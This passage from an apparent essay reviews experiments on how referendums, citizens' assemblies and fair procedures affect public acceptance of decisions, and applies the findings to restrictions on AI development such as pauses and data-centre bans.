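Changing the procedure affects acceptance only by changing how people view the process, so its effect is A × B. Because A and B are both less than 1, the product is smaller than either. The outcome affects acceptance directly (D) and also through people's view of the process (C × B), because people who got what they wanted judge the process more favorably. Its total effect is D + C × B.

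In one experiment, researchers recruited 312 adult bus and train travellers at Gothenburg Central Station and asked them to imagine a decision on banning religious symbols in local schools, made either by citizens in a referendum or by expert administrators. All the variables run from 0 to 1, and the estimates were 0.285 for A, 0.378 for B, 0.196 for C and 0.323 for D.

Arrangement: A × B = 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

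Outcome: D + C × B = 0.323 + (0.196 × 0.378) = 0.397

In this experiment, the referendum's effect on acceptance that did not operate through perceived fairness was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding it brings the referendum's total effect to 0.097. On the original seven-point scale, holding a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 of a point, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4 points.

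An even fairer procedure could not have closed this gap. Even if the referendum had changed everyone's view of the process from completely unfair to completely fair, acceptance would have risen by 0.378, slightly less than the effect of the outcome.

B, the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, is the weakest part of the model because the researchers could not randomly assign people's sense of fairness. They measured fairness and acceptance after the decision and assumed that fairness influenced acceptance. They admit that this is probably an oversimplification, since people who are content with a decision may rate the process more generously. The total effect of the arrangement does not depend on this assumption, because the researchers estimated it by comparing people they had randomly assigned to different arrangements.

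### How much the procedure mattered

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments of this kind in Sweden, mostly with secondary-school students. Fifteen compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other 12 varied how a single arrangement worked, for example whether people could discuss the proposal first. Eighteen of the 27 used vignettes, and the other nine were the classroom experiments, in which each class had to donate its money to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration.

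The table gives results from some of the comparisons and from a later population survey. All figures are on the 0-to-1 scale, and an asterisk marks those not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Arrangement's effect on perceived fairness (A) | Arrangement's total effect on acceptance | Outcome's total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts, religious symbols | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
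| Class vote or representatives, real money | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.155 |
| Expert decision with or without discussion, real money | 0.166 | 0.015* | 0.177 |
| Class vote with or without discussion, real money | −0.038* | 0.014* | 0.364 |
| Fair or manipulated class vote, real money | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or council, begging ban (survey) | 0.123 | 0.024* | 0.416 |

The third row is the closest to a public consultation, since students could speak but experts decided. Discussion made the process seem fairer but had no detectable effect on acceptance. With only 118 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though probably not one as large as the effect of the outcome. When students could vote, letting them discuss the proposal first did not improve their view of the process.

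The manipulated vote had one of the largest effects of any arrangement. After a class had voted, the experimenters sided with the losing option and made the students vote again. These students were noticeably less willing to accept the result than those whose first vote had counted. An authority may therefore lose more acceptance by rigging a process than it can gain by improving an already decent one. Esaiasson and colleagues similarly conclude that democratic governments would gain little acceptance by refining their present procedures.

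They describe the outcome's total effect as consistently about twice as strong as the arrangement's, but their figures suggest a wider gap. The outcome had a statistically significant total effect in all 27 experiments, while the arrangement had one in only seven. The unweighted average estimate is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the arrangement, which equals about two points and a quarter of a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale.

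In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted rated the process as significantly fairer. This effect was often at least as large as that of the arrangement.

Because most of the participants were young and the issues sometimes remote, Esaiasson and colleagues added a survey experiment with 1,001 randomly recruited Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, then a heated national issue. Respondents learned that either the municipal council or a local referendum had decided the matter. They considered the referendum fairer, but it raised acceptance by only about 0.14 of a point out of seven, a difference that could be due to chance, while getting the decision they wanted raised acceptance by 2.5 points. Losing lowered perceived fairness by about twice as much as the referendum raised it, so people who lost a referendum would tend to think the process less fair than people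 who had won in the council.

These figures combine winners and losers, so they could understate a benefit that only losers feel. The researchers randomly assigned the outcome of the begging decision, so about half of the respondents lost. If the referendum had no effect on winners, the average effect of 0.14 points would mean an effect of about 0.3 points for losers, which is small compared with the 2.5-point drop caused by losing. Bans on begging and on data centres are both local prohibitions that residents can vote on. If residents reacted to the two in the same way, a referendum would do little to reconcile opponents to a data-centre ban.

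### Perceived fairness in the meta-analyses

Research that asks people how fair a process was gives a more hopeful impression. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 69 samples with 50,814 people. The average correlation between perceived procedural fairness and favourable political attitudes was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect relationship. It was 0.51 for attitudes to political institutions and 0.40 for attitudes to particular laws, plans and decisions. The results varied greatly between studies, but the correlation was about the same for real and hypothetical situations.

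A typical example is a Swedish study by Grimes of new railway lines. According to Gulevich and colleagues, people who thought the state rail administration had acted fairly trusted it more and were more likely to agree with its decision to build. But some residents may have called the process fair because they were pleased about the railway, so this result does not show that a fairer planning process would have produced more agreement.

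In the begging survey, perceived fairness was strongly linked to acceptance (B = 0.467), but replacing the council with a referendum had almost no effect on acceptance. Gulevich and colleagues included experiments by Esaiasson's team in their meta-analysis, so the same research can support both a substantial correlation and a negligible effect of procedure. They left out experiments that changed a procedure without asking people how fair it was, and studies that asked about only one element of fairness, such as voice. Their average therefore indicates that people who see a process as fair also tend to support the result, but it does not measure how much support an authority would gain by holding a hearing.

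A meta-analysis of public opinion on climate taxes and laws combined 89 datasets with 119,465 participants in 33 countries. Of the 15 factors examined, perceived fairness also had the strongest correlation with public support here, at 0.65, followed by the belief that a policy would be effective, at 0.54. Knowledge about climate change had a correlation of only 0.14, which gives little reason to expect that informing people would convert many opponents.

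However, the strongest correlation, 0.73, was with distributional fairness, which concerns how a policy shares costs and benefits among groups. The correlation with whether people thought the policy was fair to them personally was much weaker, at 0.17. The researchers did not separately examine the fairness of the decision-making process, and they excluded studies that experimentally manipulated factors such as how a policy was presented. They also counted support for a policy and intentions to vote for it as public opinion, which is closer to agreeing with a policy than to accepting one you opposed.

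The climate findings are still relevant to AI because they suggest that a restriction's content may matter more than how an authority adopts it. People might resent a compute limit that exempts the largest companies even if a citizens' assembly had proposed it. If so, participation would help mainly by changing how the rule distributes the burden.

### Accepting the decision and trusting the authority

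Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that Esaiasson and colleagues set too high a standard. They say a participatory process should be compared with ordinary representative government, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. They analysed 12 experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. One asked Dutch participants to imagine that their municipality planned a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees (see the paper's appendix). In all 12 experiments, people judged a participatory process fairer than a representative one, even when they disliked the result.

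This strengthens the evidence for path A, including among losers, but Esaiasson and colleagues had also found that people usually see direct votes as fairer. The disagreement is mainly about how much difference this makes. A government choosing between two procedures has good reason to prefer the one that losers find fairer, and Werner and Marien are right that a remaining gap between winners and losers does not count against that procedure. But fairness ratings alone cannot show that losers became more willing to accept the decision.

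Fair procedures may also have a larger effect on how people see the authority. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, adapted the Swedish design for a survey of 939 people in Portugal before the 2017 local elections. Participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, but the process varied. In the two versions that tested voice, citizens either could speak at a public meeting or had no say because the executive decided in private. The total effect of voice on satisfaction with the mayor's office was about twice that of the outcome (0.42 against 0.20 in standardised units). Transparency and neutrality also had larger effects than the outcome.

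The Portuguese experiment differed from the Swedish ones in important ways that could explain their apparently conflicting results. Few people would be upset to see either Portuguese project go ahead, so losing mattered little to participants. The experiment also compared good procedures with plainly bad ones, such as a mayor consulting only local politicians from his own party. And it measured satisfaction with the mayor's office, not acceptance of the decision. Within their own studies, Leung and colleagues found that procedural fairness mattered more than the outcome when people judged the authority but less when they judged the decision. Tyler's measure, willingness to vote for a politician, also concerns the authority.

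A government that consulted the public before a pause might therefore improve its standing without making the pause much more acceptable. That could still be useful, because voters may keep a government they respect in office long enough to enforce an unpopular rule.

Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures might build trust in authorities over the long term, even if they do little to make people accept any particular decision. If so, one-off experiments would underestimate their value. But none of the experiments followed people for years, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

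### Moral conviction and important issues

Process may matter less to people who see the decision as a moral question. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome give little weight to procedural fairness. In the Swedish model, this would make D so large that B hardly matters. Tyler's experiments fit this idea loosely. The outcome outweighed procedure by more in the abortion experiment than in the job-training one, although the two samples differed and nobody measured how moral each issue seemed to participants. Fair procedures still had some effect in the abortion experiment.

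An issue can also be important to people for practical reasons. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist ran survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which experts made a decision with or without public input. According to Esaiasson and colleagues, public input made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Earle and Siegrist measured willingness to support the decision-makers' efforts, so even the gain in support for the authority seems to shrink when people feel they have a lot at stake.

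*Do Direct-Democratic Procedures Lead To Higher Acceptance Than Political Representation?* (Llorente-Saguer, Towfigh and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite view. It argues that people want direct control over decisions that affect their core interests, but accept decisions on less important matters equally well however they are made. The two positions are compatible if people want a vote on important issues and find a chance to comment inadequate. The Swedish begging survey counts against this explanation, however, since even a referendum on a prominent issue barely increased acceptance.

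Opponents of AI restrictions may care about the outcome for moral or practical reasons, and supporters can care just as strongly. A well-run consultation that rejects a pause is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks unrestricted development could end in catastrophe.

### Losing again and again

Any trust that fair procedures build may also decline if the same people keep losing. Researchers tested this in Ireland in early 2019, a few months before a real referendum on divorce. They asked 2,146 people to vote in three hypothetical referendums, on shortening the waiting time for divorce, lowering the voting age and removing a constitutional passage about women's life in the home. After each vote, they told participants whether the majority had agreed with them, using invented results assigned at random.

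After the first vote, losers were 1.79 points less willing than winners to accept the result, on a scale from one to seven. Among people who lost the third vote, losing both earlier votes reduced acceptance about twice as much as losing one. Perceived fairness also fell with each loss, although the voting procedure stayed the same. This fits path C in the Swedish model, and it means that a fair procedure can come to seem unfair to people who never benefit from it.

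Confidence in the political system was more resilient, and losing one or two votes had no detectable effect on it. Compared with people who won all three votes, people who lost all three were less satisfied with democracy, by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 10, and less trusting of politicians and political institutions, by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 40. These effects are small. They might be larger in real life, where losing has consequences, or smaller, because real votes are usually months or years apart. Only people who lost all three votes had never won, so the researchers also could not tell whether the third loss itself lowered confidence or whether a single win would have preserved it.

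Restrictions on AI could easily burden some of the same people repeatedly. A programmer who relies on AI tools, for example, could lose out from a ban on data centres, an AI pause and stricter rules for chatbots. She might accept the first restriction after a fair hearing, but by the third she could reasonably begin to doubt that a hearing would ever go her way.

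## Whether a citizens' assembly persuades people who were not in it

Unlike a referendum, which gives every voter a say, a citizens' assembly lets perhaps a hundred people discuss an issue at length, and everyone else hears about it on the news, if at all. An assembly could therefore make a limit on AI more acceptable to a whole country only if people outside it accept other citizens' participation as a substitute for their own. Survey experiments suggest that some people do, mostly those who distrust politicians. The gain in acceptance is modest, and it can disappear if the authorities reject the assembly's advice or the public learns that its members were unrepresentative.

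### Losing inside the assembly

People who take part have the best reasons to think an assembly is fair. In *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues studied about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, who spent a weekend in June 2023 discussing four possible reforms of the city's elections. The members voted on the reforms, so some lost after hearing the arguments and making their own. The losers embraced the results, according to the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*, a summary of the study for general readers. They might not have, since Blais and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a vote can turn members of a deliberative body against each other.

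However, the conditions were favourable, because the members had all volunteered and changes to local election rules impose little burden on most people. A single assembly also cannot show how the same residents would have reacted if the city council had made the same decisions without them. Longueuil has about 250,000 inhabitants, so about 2,500 people had no part in the assembly for every member who did. A national assembly on AI would have far more non-members per member.

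### An Irish experiment on decision losers

Ireland is a good place to study how citizens' assemblies affect people who were not in them. Its governments have convened several prominent assemblies, and about two-thirds of Irish voters have heard of the one whose recommendations led to the abortion referendum. In the winter of 2020–21, Germann, Marien and Muradova asked 1,309 Irish adults whether they supported a universal basic income that would pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and raise taxes (*Scaling Up?*, 2022). The researchers then described how the country had supposedly decided the matter. In every version, the decision went against what the respondent had just said they wanted.

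In each version, either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Before that, there was either no assembly, an assembly that recommended what the respondent wanted, or one that recommended the opposite. The final decision always went against the respondent, so when it followed the assembly's recommendation, the respondent disliked that recommendation. In the versions with an assembly, for example, a supporter of basic income would read that parliament or the voters had rejected it, either on the assembly's advice or despite the assembly's support.

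Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, both on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings. An asterisk marks the one estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature of the process | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Any assembly, compared with none | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Assembly with an honoured recommendation | 0.96 | 0.58 |
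| Assembly with an overruled recommendation | 0.45 | 0.14* |
| Referendum, compared with parliament | 1.47 | 1.15 |

The assembly raised perceived fairness about twice as much as acceptance. This fits the Swedish model of Esaiasson and colleagues, in which only part of any gain in perceived fairness carries over to acceptance. An honoured assembly had about half the effect of a referendum, perhaps because a referendum lets everybody vote and settles the matter, while an assembly only advises.

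The estimates also give a predicted acceptance score for each process. Parliament alone scores 5.58, an honoured recommendation adds 0.58, and a referendum adds 1.17. (The last figure differs slightly from the table because this calculation treats honoured and overruled assemblies separately.)

Parliament alone: 5.58

Honoured assembly, then parliament: 5.58 + 0.58 = 6.16

Referendum alone: 5.58 + 1.17 = 6.75

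Honoured assembly, then referendum: 5.58 + 0.58 + 1.17 = 7.33

These sums are based on the assumption that an assembly adds the same amount whoever makes the final decision. Without that assumption, the scores are 5.52 for parliament alone, 6.32 for parliament after an honoured assembly, 6.79 for a referendum alone and 7.12 for a referendum after an honoured assembly. The assembly then adds 0.80 before a vote in parliament but only 0.33 before a referendum, although this difference could be due to chance. Either way, an honoured assembly followed by a referendum scores highest, and losers are already slightly above the middle of the scale when parliament decides alone.

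Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of an honoured assembly is about 0.06. In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome had an average effect of 0.33. If Irish respondents minded losing about as much as the Swedes did, an honoured assembly would make up for less than a fifth of the loss.

Germann and colleagues also checked whether the assembly had changed people's minds about basic income. Respondents were about equally likely to change their minds in all six versions, so the gain in acceptance seems to be a fair process effect. The cause of that effect is less clear. When politicians honour an assembly's recommendation, losers learn that politicians listened to citizens, but also that a group of ordinary people studied the question and disagreed with them. The experiment cannot separate these two messages, because in a yes-or-no decision a loser always gets both.

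An overruled assembly did no detectable harm. The researchers expected people to resent politicians who rejected citizens' advice more than other voters who did so, but found no clear difference. However, respondents read about only one rejected recommendation, whereas real governments have dropped dozens of an assembly's proposals at once.

### Distrust of politicians and distrust of assemblies

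Nearly all of the assembly's effect came from people with little trust in politicians (five or less out of ten). People with more trust gave about the same ratings whether or not there was an assembly, even if its recommendation prevailed, though a referendum still raised their ratings a little. How important people thought basic income was, and how strongly they felt about it, made little difference. This counts against the argument by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues that people care about having a direct say only when an issue matters to them, although comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the main results.

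Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in South Korea in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*. They told 2,083 adults about two local plans, one to build a park and one to merge schools. The local authority had either consulted a citizens' forum or decided without public participation. Respondents thought the process was more legitimate if there had been a forum, whether they supported or opposed the plan. The effect was larger among people with stronger anti-elite attitudes, such as those who agreed that elected officials talk a lot but do not act. It was close to zero among people with a better opinion of elites.

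The forum had a larger effect on opponents of the school merger than on its supporters, but for the park it had a larger effect on supporters. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because a merger closes somebody's school, so the people who lose have more need of a fair hearing, while nobody loses much from a park. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a conjecture. If it is right, an assembly would help losers most when a restriction takes something from identifiable people, such as a service they use.

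These findings seem to conflict with those of Ståhl and colleagues, who found that a hearing did little to reconcile people to a decision by an authority they thought was biased. The results may differ because of who was listening. In the Swedish laboratory, the supervisor whom students suspected of bias was also the one who asked for their opinion, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly are not politicians. Someone who distrusts politicians could be reassured if they followed an assembly's recommendation, and still think it pointless to testify before a parliamentary committee.

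By this reasoning, an assembly should not persuade people who distrust assemblies. Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, found evidence of this in the experiment closest to a test of emergency restrictions. In April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, they showed 1,047 Americans and 1,041 Britons a news item in which the authorities extended the lockdown until 15 May. In one version, the decision followed a recommendation from an assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who met online for five days. In two others, it followed either hearings by a cross-party committee of politicians or an online consultation open to anyone. A fourth version mentioned no such process. Respondents then said how willing they were to comply "for as long as it takes".

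None of the processes significantly changed willingness to comply. On an 11-point scale, the assembly changed it by −0.19, the committee by −0.08 and the consultation by 0.00. But the assembly's effect depended on how much people trusted assemblies to make informed decisions. At a trust of zero, the model predicts a score of 7.09 with the assembly and 7.91 without it, a difference of −0.82. At a trust of ten, it predicts 9.61 and 9.36, a difference of +0.25. If the effect changes linearly between those points, it reaches zero at a trust of about 7.7. Average trust was only about 5.8, so the assembly's effect on the typical respondent, if any, was slightly negative.

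Muradova and Suiter had also expected the assembly to put off people who wanted strong, centralised government in a crisis. Instead, it seemed to put off people who disliked heavy-handed measures. They suggest that such people want a say themselves and do not want other citizens to lead them. They warn that the effects are small, vary with the statistical model and may not replicate.

The experiment was a hard test because most respondents did not oppose the decision. People at that time overwhelmingly supported the lockdown, and average willingness to comply was already 8.35 in the United States and 9.03 in Britain, which left little room for it to rise. The timing may also have mattered, because convening an assembly takes time, and Muradova and Suiter thought that news of one might make people take the danger less seriously.

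A government that wanted to halt AI development after a serious incident would face the same difficulty. If officials waited for an assembly, people may ask why they delayed or doubt that the danger was urgent. Muradova and Suiter suggest that assemblies could be more useful before or after a crisis than during one. An assembly on AI could discuss in advance what kind of incident should trigger a pause and what should end it.

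### Who sits in the assembly

Part of an assembly's appeal is that its members are supposed to resemble everyone else. To find out how much this matters, Germann ran another experiment with 1,308 residents of Ireland in late 2022, reported in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*. The policy was again basic income, and the respondents again always lost. This time parliament always made the final decision, and it always followed the assembly's recommendation if there was one. The experiment varied what respondents were told about the members. The table shows the effect of each kind of assembly compared with none, converted to the 0-to-10 scale of the earlier experiment.

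| Members of the assembly | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirror the population | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 points too many graduates | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 points too many people with the opposing view | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 points too many graduates | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 points too many people with the opposing view | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A skew of only five percentage points cut the gain in acceptance by at least half. A surplus of 20 points on the other side of the argument eliminated the gain. Graduates disliked an excess of graduates about as much as other people did, so respondents did not just want more people like themselves.

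The gain of 1.7 points from a representative assembly is about twice the 0.80 in the earlier experiment, for the same policy in the same country. This is possibly because the earlier respondents knew only that organisers had chosen the members at random, whereas these respondents read that the members closely matched the population. The two experiments also recruited respondents through different companies, which may have contributed. The gains of 0.5 and 0.8 points from slightly skewed assemblies are probably a better guide to the effect of real assemblies.

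Real assemblies are rarely representative, because most people turn down the invitation. Only 3% of the people invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and only 70% of those selected turned up. For British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, the figures were 7% and 63%. People who accept tend to be older and better educated, and more of them are men.

Chance can also make an assembly unrepresentative. Suppose half of a country supports a pause in AI development, and organisers choose 100 people purely by lot, all of whom attend. The expected number of supporters is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. More than a third of such assemblies will have at least 55 supporters or at most 45, enough of a skew for one side to complain about. Organisers can prevent this by setting quotas for people's views on the issue, as Germann recommends, but they rarely do.

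The results were less worrying in a study of a real assembly. In 2022 the government of Luxembourg convened 60 people to discuss climate policy. While they were still meeting, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, in *Fair Enough?*, gave members of the public true information about who was taking part and asked how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one. Some of the information was unflattering. For example, 43% of the assembly's members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. None of the information had a significant effect on acceptance among respondents as a whole. Average acceptance was 6.2 out of ten among those who received no information and close to that in the other groups.

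Some groups did respond. People who had been sceptical of the assembly became half a point more accepting if they learned that its share of Luxembourg nationals exactly matched the population's. Those who had been enthusiastic became less accepting if they learned that it had too few people with little education, or too many who supported the government or put the environment first. As in Ireland, well-educated people did not want their own group to dominate, and they became almost a point less accepting when they read that less educated people were underrepresented. But the researchers made many such comparisons, and most of the significant results are weak enough that a few could be flukes.

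The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different situations. Germann compared having an assembly with not having one, and his respondents knew that a skewed assembly had recommended what they opposed. Those who read about a surplus of opponents could reasonably connect it to the recommendation. In Luxembourg everyone knew there was an assembly, but it had not yet recommended anything. People apparently accept a skewed membership until the assembly recommends something they oppose. An assembly on AI that attracted mainly worried people might therefore seem acceptable until it proposed a pause, which would give supporters of faster development a reason to look up who was on it.

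### What the assembly recommends

Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, also used a real assembly and found that its advice mattered more than its design. In April 2021, 33 citizens met online for three days to comment on the Finnish government's plans for cutting emissions. The researchers gave 2,992 Finns different descriptions of this assembly. Each description could include any combination of four details: that university researchers had organised it, that its members reflected the population, that they had questioned experts, and what they had said about one of the proposals.

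Only reading an extract from the jury's statement raised people's overall trust in the jury. Averaged across the versions, trust was about 5.6 out of ten among people who read an extract and 5.2 among those who did not. Information about how organisers had chosen the members made people more confident that the jury represented diverse views and would have political influence, but did not increase overall trust.

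The extract was about lowering the price of climate-friendly food. The jury endorsed tax cuts and other positive incentives, and said the government should not artificially raise the price of any food. Hardly anyone would lose from such a policy, so readers may have trusted the jury more just because they liked what it said. Himmelroos and colleagues think the extract may have reassured people who feared that climate policy would hurt them, and it raised trust among those who opposed stronger action on climate change. But a jury that recommended a ban on popular chatbots could not reassure people in the same way.

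When an assembly proposes something burdensome, the content of the proposal matters at least as much as the process behind it. Researchers surveyed Luxembourgers about the climate assembly's actual proposals and found that agreement with a proposal was the strongest predictor of accepting its implementation. Among people who disagreed with a proposal, those who thought climate assemblies were fair and legitimate were more accepting of its implementation. This is some evidence of the fair process effect in a real case, although it is only a correlation.

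### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different outcomes, and the effects tend to be smaller for outcomes closer to what people would do. Assemblies clearly improved ratings of fairness and legitimacy in Ireland and South Korea. They had a smaller effect on acceptance in the first Irish experiment, and no detectable effect on willingness to obey a lockdown. Kim and colleagues did not measure acceptance.

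The studies also used different comparisons. South Koreans in the group without a forum read that the authority had decided without public participation, which draws attention to the lack of it. The lockdown story without an assembly did not mention any process, so readers had no particular reason to miss one. A government that hopes to benefit from an assembly should probably expect results closer to those of the lockdown study, because news reports about a decision seldom mention that the public was not consulted.

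Respondents also had different stakes. All the Irish respondents had lost, whereas most people in the lockdown experiment supported the policy, and the Finns read a proposal that few people would mind. So the Irish results are the most relevant to people who oppose a restriction on AI, while the other results are more relevant to the public as a whole.

### Why defer to strangers?

Even if people accept an assembly's advice, it is not obvious that they should. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens who did not deliberate have no good reason to defer to the few who did. According to Himmelroos and colleagues, she thinks blind deference to an assembly would harm democracy, which needs the wider public to take part in the argument. On this view, an assembly's recommendation is one consideration among many, and using it to settle a question bypasses the public.

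One reply is that people already defer to others on most political questions, because nobody has time to study them all. The political theorists Mark Warren and Michael MacKenzie argue that an assembly could serve as a trusted proxy. Its members have no political careers to protect, they resemble the public, and they have heard the evidence. A person who follows the assembly's advice on AI may be better informed than one who follows a party leader or a technology executive.

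The two main reasons for trusting the members are that they resemble other citizens when they arrive and that the assembly teaches them things other citizens don't know, but these reasons can conflict. If the members come to support a compute limit after a week of expert testimony, they no longer think like the people they represent. An outsider can see that they changed their minds, but she can't tell whether the evidence would have changed hers too, or whether the organisers chose one-sided experts.

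Publishing the members' reasons partly answers this objection, because people can judge the arguments for themselves. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for voters. Himmelroos and colleagues cite research finding that reading these statements helped people learn facts about the issue and consider other perspectives. Other theorists propose that assemblies should mainly provoke wider public debate. Assemblies can also let outsiders contribute, as Ireland's did by inviting submissions from the public. The assembly in the lockdown experiment gave outsiders no way to contribute, and Muradova and Suiter think this may have put some people off.

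A more direct answer is to hold a referendum afterwards, so that the assembly informs voters rather than replacing them. This combination also produced the greatest acceptance in the first Irish experiment. It suits a local limit on data centres better than rules about what chatbots may say, because companies write those rules and may revise them several times a year.

Lafont's objection is strongest when officials expect people to change their opinion of a policy because an assembly endorsed it. People on the losing side can accept a decision without thinking that the assembly was right, as the Irish respondents seem to have done. But those who were not invited still had no voice in the assembly, and people who believe they should have a say in rules that affect them may not think an equal chance of being invited is the same as being heard.

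### From answers to behaviour

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read a short text and answered questions about it. Germann points out that, in earlier research on political procedures, scenario experiments have generally produced results similar to those of field experiments and observational studies. That similarity is stronger evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size when a restriction requires people to give something up.

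Ireland never introduced the basic income scheme, so none of the respondents had to pay the higher taxes or go without the payments. The South Koreans were judging decisions in other towns. Even the lockdown experiment, which concerned a real restriction, recorded only what people said they would do, and they may have exaggerated their willingness to obey because that was the respectable answer.

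The experiments also gave the assembly far more attention than it would usually get. Muradova and Suiter made respondents keep their news item on the screen for at least 20 seconds. In the first Irish experiment, 22% of respondents still could not correctly recall whether there had been an assembly, and 40% could not recall the final decision. The results were similar among those who remembered everything, but a real assembly would have to compete with other news for attention. It would also have opponents, who might run advertisements calling the members ignorant or accuse the organisers of bias, and the scenarios included no such attacks from companies or party leaders.

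People who say they accept an AI restriction might not act accordingly. A user might tell a survey that she accepts a rule about what chatbots must refuse, then switch to a model that doesn't follow it. A voter might accept a ban on data centres until his electricity company blames the ban for a lost investment, then support a candidate who promises repeal. The people who could do most to evade a limit on training large models work for AI developers, and none of these surveys set out to question them.

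## What happens when the public is heard and then ignored

Governments that ask a citizens' assembly for advice usually keep the right to reject it, and many do. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites an OECD count of 55 mini-publics. Authorities implemented all the recommendations in about four out of ten cases, some in five, and none in one. A government could therefore easily weaken or drop an assembly's proposal to pause AI development. If it did, the public might accept its policy less than if it had never asked, at least among people who notice. If nobody notices, a consultation that changed nothing may still make people content, which is troubling for a different reason.

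### What makes participation tokenistic

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation in American programmes for poor neighbourhoods by how much power they gave residents. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to "educate" or "cure" people. Arnstein calls the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents can hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. On the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents can negotiate with officials or outvote them.

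Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, called a meeting about a funding proposal that residents had not helped to write. They told the crowd that the meeting was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. One observer thought this was a little like asking who favours motherhood, since almost everyone would say yes.

In the Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues, an assembly with no power to decide still raised acceptance when its recommendation prevailed. Arnstein judges participation by who holds power, so she would class any purely advisory assembly as tokenistic, however seriously the government takes it. Her definition of tokenism is therefore too broad for predicting acceptance. People seem to resent having no chance of influence, or being overruled without reasons.

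### Voice that leaves people angrier

Giving people a say but no influence can leave them more dissatisfied than giving them no say at all, which psychologists call the frustration effect. Robert Folger and his colleagues found signs of it in experiments published in 1979. Having a say generally made an unequal allocation easier to accept, which they named the fair process effect, but it could backfire when participants learned that their peers also thought the allocation was unfair.

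The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse produced the effect more directly with a money game, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe. One player decided how to divide $20 with the other. Participants believed the roles were randomly assigned, but the decider was always an associate of the researchers and always kept $17. Participants who could speak before the decision found the decider less fair, and were less satisfied with the division, than those who could not.

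Lind and colleagues' goal-setting experiment had the opposite result. Students who gave their opinion too late to matter still found the procedure fairer than students who gave none. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes details that may explain the difference. The experimenter told these students that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments, then listened and calmly repeated the decision. The students had no reason to expect a change, and he had no obvious personal interest in the goal. In the money game, people spoke while the division still seemed open, and the person they spoke to kept whatever they did not get.

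Expectations probably matter a lot here. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want, so a hearing can raise hopes that the decision then disappoints. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990), an experiment in which 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal, found that the procedure seemed fairer when the person in charge treated people considerately, and also when people's comments could affect the result.

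These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they suggest that people are most likely to be frustrated when they expect to have influence and the decision-maker gains by ignoring them. Both conditions would hold if an AI company asked its users about a restriction that would cut its revenue, then rejected it despite their support.

### The cost of ignoring an assembly

Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether ignoring a citizens' assembly also annoys people who were never in it. In June and July 2020, they asked 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, to rank eight transport measures, such as spending on bicycle lanes. Respondents then read an invented newspaper story. In most versions, the Flemish government had gathered 50 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended two of the measures for an extra €10 million in spending. The story said this advice was not binding. The government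 then adopted both measures, one or neither, and replaced any it rejected with others from the list. In the comparison version, the government chose two measures after internal discussion.

The table shows how two of these responses changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, relative to the comparison group. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Measure | Government followed the citizens | Government ignored the citizens |
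|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | small gain* | −0.24 |

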